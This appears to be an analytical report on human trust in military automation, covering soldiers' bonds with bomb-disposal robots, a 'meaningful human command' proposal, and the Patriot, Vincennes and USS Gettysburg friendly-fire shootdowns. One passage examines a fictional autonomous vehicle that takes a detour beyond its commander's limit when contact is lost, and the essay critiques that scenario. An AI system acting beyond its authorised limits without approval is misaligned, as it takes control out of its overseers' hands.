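In another popular story, a robot cleared mines by setting them off, losing a leg each time. When it was dragging itself forward on its last leg, the Army colonel in charge stopped the test and called it "inhumane". The robot's designer, Mark Tilden, was delighted with its performance and asked what was wrong.

The story comes from a 2007 Washington Post article by Joel Garreau about soldiers and their robots. Bioethics Today's *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend* recommended the article as touching, and Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* reprinted the passage about the test. The story, too, is a single anecdote. It follows Tilden's view of events and does not name the colonel, who might describe them differently or have had other reasons for stopping.

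If the story is accurate, the colonel stopped a machine that was working well, which is a form of disuse, but he did so for a reason other than distrust. The story is still weak evidence about soldiers in combat. Nothing in it suggests that the colonel had worked with the robot or owed it his life, so he seems to have felt pity at the sight of it rather than a bond built up over months. The robot also moved on legs like an injured animal, whereas Carpenter's participants used tracked machines. Stopping it only cut short a test, and the colonel might have let it continue if soldiers had been waiting to cross the minefield.

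### Whether attachment endangers missions

People often use these stories to warn that soldiers will bond with robots, protect them because of that bond, and lose time or lives doing so. Each claim needs its own evidence.

There is fairly good evidence that some soldiers bond with robots. Carpenter's participants described affection and loss, although the robots' design did nothing to encourage these feelings. In ISPR's *Our evolving relationships with robots* (2016), she points out that the machines have tracks and claws and look like neither people nor animals. But nobody measured how strong the attachment was, and naming a robot is weak evidence of attachment, since soldiers also name guns, trucks and ships. Operators of popular or long-serving robots may also have been more willing to give an interview.

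The evidence that this bond leads soldiers to protect robots is much weaker. Carpenter concludes from her participants' own accounts that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. Brady, who had named his robot Elly, said he would much rather lose a robot than a person. He admitted to some reluctance, but mainly because every robot handled differently and he would have to learn a new one after four months with the old one. A team might also hold a robot back because it is expensive, or because one of them would have to approach the bomb if the robot were lost. An observer who saw only the hesitation could not tell whether it came from affection or from one of these other reasons.

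Self-reports are not enough to rule out an effect of attachment on decisions. Bomb-disposal specialists take pride in setting their emotions aside, so they might not notice or admit that fondness for a robot had delayed them. Carpenter's 12 standard questions did not cover sending a robot into danger, which came up only in follow-up questions. Even if all 23 participants had been a random sample and had truthfully denied any effect, attachment could still influence about one specialist in eight. Carpenter writes that she had less information about whether social behaviour towards robots strongly influenced decisions.

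News coverage made the finding sound more certain than it was. The headline of PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented the possibility as Carpenter's conclusion. Armstrong reports more carefully that the participants denied any effect and that Carpenter wondered whether there might be one anyway. But Armstrong also quotes her as saying that emotional attachment "will affect your decision-making", a prediction her interviews did not test.

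There is even less evidence that soldiers lose lives or time by protecting robots. The Reddit commenter who described the funeral also described a mission in which a large robot got stuck while clearing a bomb from a bridge. The team sent a smaller robot, named Danny DeVito, to drag it back. The smaller robot was too weak, so it hooked a rope to the large one and the soldiers pulled. This took time, but the team had good reason to recover an expensive machine however they felt about it. Danny DeVito also went back to take the bomb apart, so the team was clearly willing to risk a named robot.

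In *Funeral Rituals For Robot Dogs*, athertonkd recounts the writer Kate Darling's analogy between robots and animals. Soldiers in the First World War became so attached to their horses that they repeatedly risked injury to rescue them from a burning building. Unlike horses, robots can't suffer, and soldiers who know this, as all of Carpenter's participants did, may behave differently when a robot is in a fire.

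An experiment could test the argument more directly. Researchers could give some teams a robot they had used for months and others an identical new one, with the same controls and number of spares. They would then record how long each team took to send its robot towards a simulated bomb, and whether anyone took a risk to recover it. If teams hesitated only when they had no spare, the cause would probably be a shortage of robots rather than affection.

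### The case for attachment

Attachment may also make soldiers better at using robots. ISPR quotes Carpenter as saying that a certain level of comfort with a critical tool is a good thing. Fido's operator kept the robot clean, charged and safely stowed, and Brady learned the quirks of Elly's controls. Simon, an experienced Marine, said colleagues could tell who was driving a robot from the way it moved, which suggests that operators develop a personal skill with it.

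However, operators may look after their robots for reasons other than affection. Fido's operator said he looked after the robot because he would have to go in its place if anything happened to it. Months of working with one robot could also make an operator both skilled and attached, without either causing the other. No one has compared the maintenance records or driving skills of operators who are attached to their robots with those of operators who are not.

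Seeing the robot as part of oneself also carries a risk. According to Armstrong, some operators felt frustrated by a robot's faults because they thought the faults reflected badly on them. Such an operator might be slow to report a problem, or might blame their own driving for a failing motor.

Armed forces can keep most of the benefits without settling whether attachment is good or bad. They can let operators practise with the robot they will take on missions, make the controls of different robots feel alike, and supply enough spares. Losing a familiar robot would then set the team back less, and the team would have less reason to hesitate before risking one. There seems little point in banning soldiers from naming their robots.

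### Commanding a robot instead of controlling it

The robots described in Carpenter's interviews did little without a person at the controls, so trusting one mostly meant trusting its radio, motors and batteries. Soldiers who work with a robot that chooses its own route also have to trust its decisions. In April 2026, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues proposed in *Meaningful Human Command* that militaries direct such robots roughly as they direct junior officers.

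Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative to "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons. Definitions vary, but they usually require a predictable system, someone who is accountable, and trained operators who have clear information and enough time and a means to intervene. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this ties a robot too closely to its operator. An enemy can jam the link between them, and a robot that waits for approval loses the advantage of speed.

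Hepworth and colleagues base their idea of "meaningful human command" on mission command, in which a commander states a mission's purpose, the intended result and the limits, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The philosopher Kate Devitt had used the phrase in 2023 for instructions that a commander sets in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues use it for a broader relationship, in which a robot could even divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other robots.

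In a fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded and it is too dangerous to send an aircraft, so the commander entrusts the soldier to an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, from a fast one over open ground to a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the middle one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time.

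On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when contact returns, and the soldier reaches the field hospital alive.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as a sign of the vehicle's competence, but they wrote the scenario's happy ending themselves, so it cannot show that a real vehicle would choose well. They also made the choice easy, since on a 40-minute journey the commander's limit would be two minutes and the detour would take just under three. A harder case would be a detour that doubled the journey while the soldier's condition worsened. The commander's order does not specify what to do if nobody answers, which is when a real vehicle would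 most need an instruction. A commander who could not have stopped the detour, and could only approve it afterwards, would still be accountable for it.

The proposal is also closer to human control than its name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues accept that control does not have to mean steering a robot by hand. A supporter of meaningful human control could agree to delegation within tested limits, provided that someone could still step in before a serious mistake. The main disagreement is over what a robot may do once nobody can reach it. Continuing may be safer than stopping for a vehicle carrying a casualty, but stopping will often be the better default for an armed robot.

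### Partners that cannot trust back

Hepworth and colleagues want researchers to study robots as partners instead of tools, but they accept that the partnership is unequal. Mission command normally depends on mutual trust, and while a commander can gain confidence in a robot from its record, the robot cannot trust the commander in return. They suggest that one-way trust may be enough if the robot is reliable and works within set limits.

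Hepworth and colleagues cite a survey by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the robots than in one where a machine directed the people. This result supports keeping people in command, although the cadets were stating a preference and had not worked in either kind of team.

Hepworth and colleagues warn about attachment in their proposal. They imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think that it had bonded with the sergeant and treat it like a military dog, when its software was giving too much weight to familiar data. Carpenter's participants were fond of machines that they steered themselves. A robot that seems to choose whom to follow gives soldiers more reason to imagine that it has feelings, and so to mistake a software fault for loyalty.

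Hepworth and colleagues propose giving robots the equivalent of a rank, to show what each is fit to do and where it belongs in the chain of command. They warn against treating robots as human and say the rank is not meant to encourage this, but soldiers were already giving robots joke promotions in 2007, and an official rank could reinforce the habit. Rank would also be a poor guide to what a robot can do. A soldier deciding whether to put a wounded friend aboard a vehicle would learn more from a label saying it has passed tests for carrying casualties on forest tracks in daylight than from its rank.

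## Overtrust in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot crew sits in a van and sees only the computer's symbols and labels, whereas soldiers can usually see when a ground robot goes wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three airmen. The crews believed false labels, but a dead transponder, missing codes and a misjudged order also contributed to the shootdowns, which later writers often treat as a standard case of overtrust.

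### Logic from a nuclear missile defence

Patriot can engage targets in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks objects, labels them and picks out threats, but a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches missiles unless a person stops it. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In both modes, operators can abort a missile in flight.

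The psychologist John Hawley began studying Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the manufacturer's engineers telling him that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly there, and a wasted interceptor would have mattered far less than a missed warhead.

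Patriot's targets fly lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and its software handled ambiguous cases poorly. In automatic mode, operators had few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode.

The Army changed its mind about automatic operation during the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) calls this trading control to the computer. Despite anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very pleased with Patriot, according to Hawley. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Pentagon then spent $3 billion on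 improving Patriot's ability to stop ballistic missiles, and quotes a complaint that telling friend from foe "clearly was not a priority". By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged this way of operating a poor match for the 2003 war. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend itself against missiles aimed at its radar, but it was not assigned to shoot at aircraft. Batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

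Targets this rare cause the false-alarm problem described earlier. If the software mislabelled one flight in 4,500 as a missile, there would be about nine false missiles alongside the nine real ones. At the same error rate, a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 flights would produce about one false missile. A crew could safely let the computer fire in the second war but not in the first.

### How the Tornado died

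The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that ground crew tested the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries, before the engines started, and that it passed. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any queries during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have set off a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and they were set correctly.

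A Patriot crew in the area was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The description was broad because it covered such missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq was known to have. The crew's screen showed a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no answer and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

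The crew lacked information that might have corrected the label. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. These figures may cover different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since it looked like an imminent threat. The difference matters because a minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, while 10 seconds would barely have been enough to read the display and query the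 target.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the Patriot system would probably have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may not survive.

### How an order to get ready fired a missile

After the Tornado incident, some Patriot units left automatic mode on but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

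On April 2, two F/A-18s were flying near the Iraqi city of Karbala on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what followed, based on a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

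The reports were less trustworthy than they seemed. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. If that happened here, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first, because the two radars were interfering with each other.

According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards a missile that wasn't there, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

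The Post instead reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Investigators may have described the order to get ready as a launch order because it led to a launch, but the published accounts don't settle this. They also seem to disagree about blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation he thought unfair and attributed to hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman, however, told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if the Army did not follow the board's recommendation.

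The table sets out what the people involved could see and what they might have done, following Hawley's version for the F/A-18.

| Who | What they saw or heard | What they might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | IFF switches set correctly and no warning of a fault | Followed the procedure for a failed IFF, had they known of the failure |
| Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | A missile symbol coming at them and no IFF reply | Held fire, or asked about the track over the radio relay |
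| First battery, April 2 | A missile track | Questioned the label before reporting it |
| Second battery, April 2 | A missile track that seemed to be aimed at them | Questioned the label despite the danger |
| Tactical director | Two batteries reporting the same missile | Checked the firing mode, left the launchers on standby, or ordered the missile aborted |
| Crew of the battery that fired | A missile track and the order to get ready | Warned that readying a launcher would fire it, or aborted the missile |

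The last column is easy to fill in two decades later, but each of these people had seconds, or perhaps a minute, to decide. Several of the options also required them to doubt something they had been trained to believe.

### What two in eleven can show

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the 2003 war, and two of them were friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2007 assessment gives the rate as 18% and calls it unacceptable. Two wrongful shootdowns in a month may well be unacceptable, but the percentage is a poor guide to how often Patriot would make such mistakes, because with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The interval also assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, but some units had changed their procedures between the two shootdowns.

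Ding counts three friendly fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. In the third, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft. That was a serious identification failure, but the Patriot was the target, so the incident does not belong in a rate of wrongful Patriot launches.

Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, a very different figure from the one based on launches. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

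Neither rate measures overtrust, because investigators would also need to know how many false missile labels the crews saw and how many they rejected. If crews saw only two and fired on both, they were accepting whatever label the computer gave, but if they saw 200 and rejected 198, they were telling false labels from real ones well and the shootdowns were rare lapses.

### How much overtrust explains

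Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked for Hawley's assessment in 2004 because he was worried about operators' lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation". Lack of vigilance is the less convincing explanation for the Tornado shootdown, because the crew noticed the track, queried it and acted within the time they had. They made an error of commission by acting on a wrong label.

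There is good evidence that the Army encouraged overtrust. The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board also found that operators learned to trust the software. Hawley goes further, reporting that crews were taught to trust the system "without question". But nobody measured how much the operators in the shootdowns trusted Patriot, so this evidence shows only what the Army taught.

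The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might also have fired even if they had doubted the label. The rules of engagement allowed them to defend themselves against an anti-radiation missile, and the track met every condition. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry blamed the rules for not being robust enough to protect a mislabeled friendly aircraft.

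Overtrust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The operators believed a false track, as they had with the Tornado, but units had put their launchers on standby because commanders had become more wary of the system. If Hawley's version is right, that precaution failed because the tactical director either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. This error, called mode confusion, can happen even to someone who trusts a machine very little.

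The mode in use also affects how to classify the mistake of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. If the F/A-18 batteries were in automatic mode, this must refer to the Tornado. In that case, human approval did not prevent that shootdown, and automatic mode cannot fully explain both incidents.

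#### Training and command climate

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills". Crews practised set procedures until they could do them quickly, and their evaluations rewarded this. The British inquiry found that the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had covered generic threats, but not those specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts.

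A crew that has practised "missile symbol, no IFF reply, fire" may shoot down a friendly aircraft out of habit, without forming any opinion of the software. To distinguish habit from overtrust, researchers could show crews a false label and ask how confident they were in it before they acted. If confidence made no difference to whether they fired, habit would be the better explanation. The investigations offer no such evidence, but habit and overtrust probably both contributed to the 2003 shootdowns.

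The command climate made the problem worse by keeping crews ignorant. Hawley's 2007 assessment reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot could mislabel its targets. Developers didn't fully fix the fault, and operator training and procedures didn't cover it. A crew that had never heard of the fault had little reason to doubt the label. It still trusted the machine more than it should have, but the people who could have corrected that trust were mostly elsewhere in the Army.

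#### Missing identification data

This is the strongest rival explanation for the Tornado shootdown. The British inquiry concluded that a reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented the Patriot system from labelling it a missile and the crew from firing. It also thought that a crew with more information about the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

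The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If aircraft often fail to reply to an IFF query because their transponders are broken, the lack of a reply is weak evidence of an enemy. A crew that treats it as strong evidence is overtrusting the IFF system, even if the crew doubts Patriot's own software.

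IFF failures explain much less about the F/A-18 shootdown. A ghost track has no transponder, so it would not answer an IFF query even if every aircraft nearby had working equipment.

#### Acquisition and software

Ding traces the shootdowns to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system. Operators mostly get to comment near the end, when major changes are expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

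Ding argues that even experienced operators could not have done much better in 2003, because the faulty identification data left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. Ding also suggests that if designers had listened to operators earlier, they might have let crews adjust the missile criteria to the local threat. The British inquiry supports this point, since it said the criteria should be based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

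The acquisition explanation explains well why known faults remained in 2003. It explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well, and Ding accepts that the ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development. The evidence that a different process would have prevented the shootdowns is also weak. Ding's example of success is scheduling software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which its developers repaired within 12 hours with help from users. A Patriot crew has no time for such a repair when a false label shows an apparent missile approaching.

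#### What each change might have prevented

Asking what would have happened if one thing had been different makes the explanations easier to compare. The Tornado column mostly follows the British inquiry's reasoning, and the F/A-18 column is an inference from Hawley's and Ding's accounts.

| One change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF on the aircraft | No missile label and no shot | Probably no effect on a ghost track |
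| Missile criteria fitted to Iraq's weapons | Might not have matched them | No clear effect |
| A crew that waited longer | Label would probably have changed | Unclear |
| Semi-automatic mode | No effect if already in use | The order to get ready would not have fired a missile |

Overtrust is a reasonable part of the explanation for the Tornado shootdown, since the aircraft could have survived if the Patriot crew had trusted the label less and waited. But a working transponder would have saved the Tornado however much the crew trusted the label. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the mode setting and the misunderstood order mattered at least as much as trust.

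*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) proposes three conditions for real human control of an air defence system. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses; understand the situation around them; and be able to question the system's choices. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been taught to trust the system but not taught its weaknesses, and they had a poor picture of the airspace and little time. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have given them the information they lacked.

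Much of the evidence about Patriot's culture comes from one person, Hawley, who had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper and saw the shootdowns as confirmation. Both Ding and the CSET study rely heavily on his work. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board provide important support on training, but the detailed account of the order to ready the launchers comes from Hawley.

### The Vincennes crew and its correct data

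In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles much as Patriot does, showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported an Iranian fighter descending towards them.

The crew expected an attack. They were already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Investigators concluded that the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected.

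The crew may not have taken in the correct identification that the West Point researchers describe it as rejecting. Ding points out that the Aegis display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic in their heads or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued fiercely for an indicator of this rate while Aegis was in development.

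There may also have been a mix-up over track numbers. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the airliner by its old number would have received an accurate report of the Navy aircraft's descent instead. Or someone may have misread the airliner's shrinking distance as falling altitude.

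On either account, the Vincennes crew did not get a correct picture from "largely correct data". The Patriot crews accepted a false label that their displays showed prominently, while the Vincennes crew missed a true one that took work to find. Calling the Patriot shootdowns a case of overtrust and the Vincennes a case of distrust is therefore too simple. Teaching crews to trust Aegis more would not have helped an operator who was looking at the wrong track.

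### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. Both systems can leave identification to people, identify targets automatically, recommend targets for people to engage, or fire unless someone intervenes. Aegis crews can also automate IFF queries, identification and the removal of false tracks separately, which gives them some of the intermediate choices that Hawley found missing from Patriot's automatic mode.

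The larger difference was in policy. The Army made automatic engagement the default and taught crews to act fast, while the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when the computer could do it alone. The CSET study therefore describes the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar machines very differently, but it does not show which approach is safer. The services had different missions and surroundings, and the study does not count how many tracks their crews handled correctly. Some of the evidence for the Navy's approach comes from a 1991 training manual, which may reflect lessons from the 1988 Vincennes disaster rather than Navy practice at the time.

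The manual is less cautious than the label "biased towards the human" suggests. It warns that IFF equipment may fail and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short, it tells sailors to assume that a contact without the correct IFF reply is an enemy. A Navy crew following that rule might also have shot down the Tornado.

### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions, and the Air Force took control of all Patriot shots. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to query the system about its labels.

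The Army also replaced the improvised use of standby with a dedicated control called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how it requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. Getting ready to fire no longer also means agreeing to fire, as it did for the tactical director. Weapon Safe cannot help a crew that consents because the system has mislabeled the target, as the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently did.

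The head of Britain's Strike Command recommended changing the Tornado's IFF so that any failure would trigger a cockpit warning, and checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off. Both measures targeted the failure that had made the first shootdown possible, and neither required Patriot crews to be more sceptical.

The Army also tried moving firing decisions from the two people in a battery's van to a larger battalion-level team that had a better view of the airspace. It tested this arrangement in 2006 with new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Simulated friendly fire, and the conditions that lead to it, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 assessment. The crews were poorly prepared, so the test could not show how well the arrangement would work with skilled crews.

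By 2011, the Pentagon's director of testing had found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer, despite recommendations to rebuild it around expertise, and that the Army still reassigned people before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

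Hawley's 2017 account seems to be the latest detailed public description of how Patriot crews perform. The two studies from 2024 reinterpret the shootdowns but offer no new test results for the crews. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

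## Telling overtrust from other causes in recent cases

An investigator who blames overtrust can easily miss a broken transponder, a poor display or an ambiguous order, as the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns showed. To separate these causes, the investigator can ask five questions in order, judging the crew only on what they could have known at the time.

1. **What did the machine report?** The exact output matters, because "missile", "unknown" and an empty screen give a crew different reasons to act.
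2. **Was it right?** If it was right and the crew rejected it, they may have trusted it too little.
3. **What else could the crew see?** A crew with no other information had nothing to weigh against the machine.
4. **Did they have time to check?** If not, much of the fault lies with whoever set the time limit or gave them too much to do.
5. **Would they have acted differently without the machine's report?** If their orders or expectations would have made them fire anyway, the report did not cause the mistake.

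Overtrust is a good explanation for a crew's decision to fire if the machine was wrong, the crew had contrary evidence and time to use it, and they would not have fired without the machine's report. A crew with no contrary evidence may also have trusted the machine too much, but then the main question is what their trainers and commanders had told them about the machine.

Investigators cannot rerun an engagement to find out what the crew would have done without the machine, but they can look at what people said before they knew the outcome, or replay the recorded data to fresh crews with the machine's report removed. Interviews afterward are less reliable, because people who know they fired on friendly forces may remember doubts they did not have.

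### Two missiles from the Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships. Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg used the Aegis system. Early on December 22, its crew mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at two of them.

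The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The ship also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. Nobody was seriously hurt.

The strike group faced a real threat that night. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said it had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. The Houthis had also responded to American air strikes sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

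The Navy released its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. This summary does not mention the ship's equipment, but the 152-page report does. The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions before publishing it.

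### What "unknown" meant

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown" contacts and that the team in the ship's combat information centre believed they were cruise missiles. None of the press accounts reports that Aegis labelled the jets as missiles. If it did not, the crew misidentified them, whereas in the Patriot shootdowns the computer misidentified the aircraft and people accepted its classification. The redacted parts of the Navy's report could change this conclusion.

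"Unknown" accurately described what the ship's computers had established, but working equipment would have established more. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) sometimes showed old data, failed to display encrypted replies or did not match them to the right tracks. It also reports that the ship kept losing Link 16, a data link over which aircraft report their identity and position. Air Force Times reports that the link was down for about three hours that evening and returned a little over two hours before the shooting.

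The crew had also lost some of their other means of checking. The cruiser had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagements because a helicopter was landing on it. An early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar problems. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but this is hard to reconcile with its own list of malfunctions.

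A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", not only the Gettysburg. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

### A missing reply from a broken system

Investigators wrote that the crew acted on an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over in the combat information centre and did not know about the IFF fault.

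Believing that a system is working is different from deferring to it, which means accepting its recommendation over one's own reading of the evidence. The Gettysburg's operators may have done all their own reasoning and still reached the wrong answer because they did not know that one of their sources had failed.

An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a crew thinks an approaching contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and they query it by IFF, to which a missile never replies. The table shows how much a missing reply should change their estimate.

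| Condition of the IFF | Friendly jets that show no reply | Chance that a contact with no reply is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Working well | 2% | 2% |
| Failing half the time | 50% | 33% |
| Completely broken | 100% | 50% |

A crew that gets no IFF reply and assumes the system is working well will be 98% sure that the contact is a missile. If the system is failing half the time, they should be only 67% sure, and if it has failed completely, the missing reply is no evidence either way. In both cases, the crew reasons correctly from a wrong belief about the equipment.

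This false belief still counts as overtrust, but training operators to challenge a computer's recommendations would do little to correct it. They need a display that warns them when IFF data are stale, and a list of faults that each shift hands to the next. To show false belief, an investigator has to establish what the operators had been told about the equipment, whereas showing deference requires finding a recommendation that the operators had reason to reject.

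The operators were partly to blame for their false belief. Several told investigators that the ship often had IFF problems, so anyone who had served aboard for a few weeks had reason to ask whether the system was working that night. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism supports a finding of overtrust in the sensors, but it does not show that anyone followed a computer's advice to fire.

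The ship's orders may have mattered more than anyone's trust. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote about the shootdown in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy published its report. He said that a ship defending a strike group under attack is expected to engage anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under that rule, an "unknown" contact flying towards the carrier is a target even if the crew has little trust in its IFF.

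Eyer also describes an automatic safeguard in which the ship sends an encrypted IFF query before each shot, and the missile system will not fire if the aircraft gives a valid reply. It depends on the same IFF data as the display, so it is likely to fail when the display does. It could even make matters worse if a crew assumes that a target is not friendly because the system did not block the shot.

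### Who knew the jets were friendly

The report mentions "multiple data points" indicating that the contacts were friendly aircraft. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent" the shootdown.

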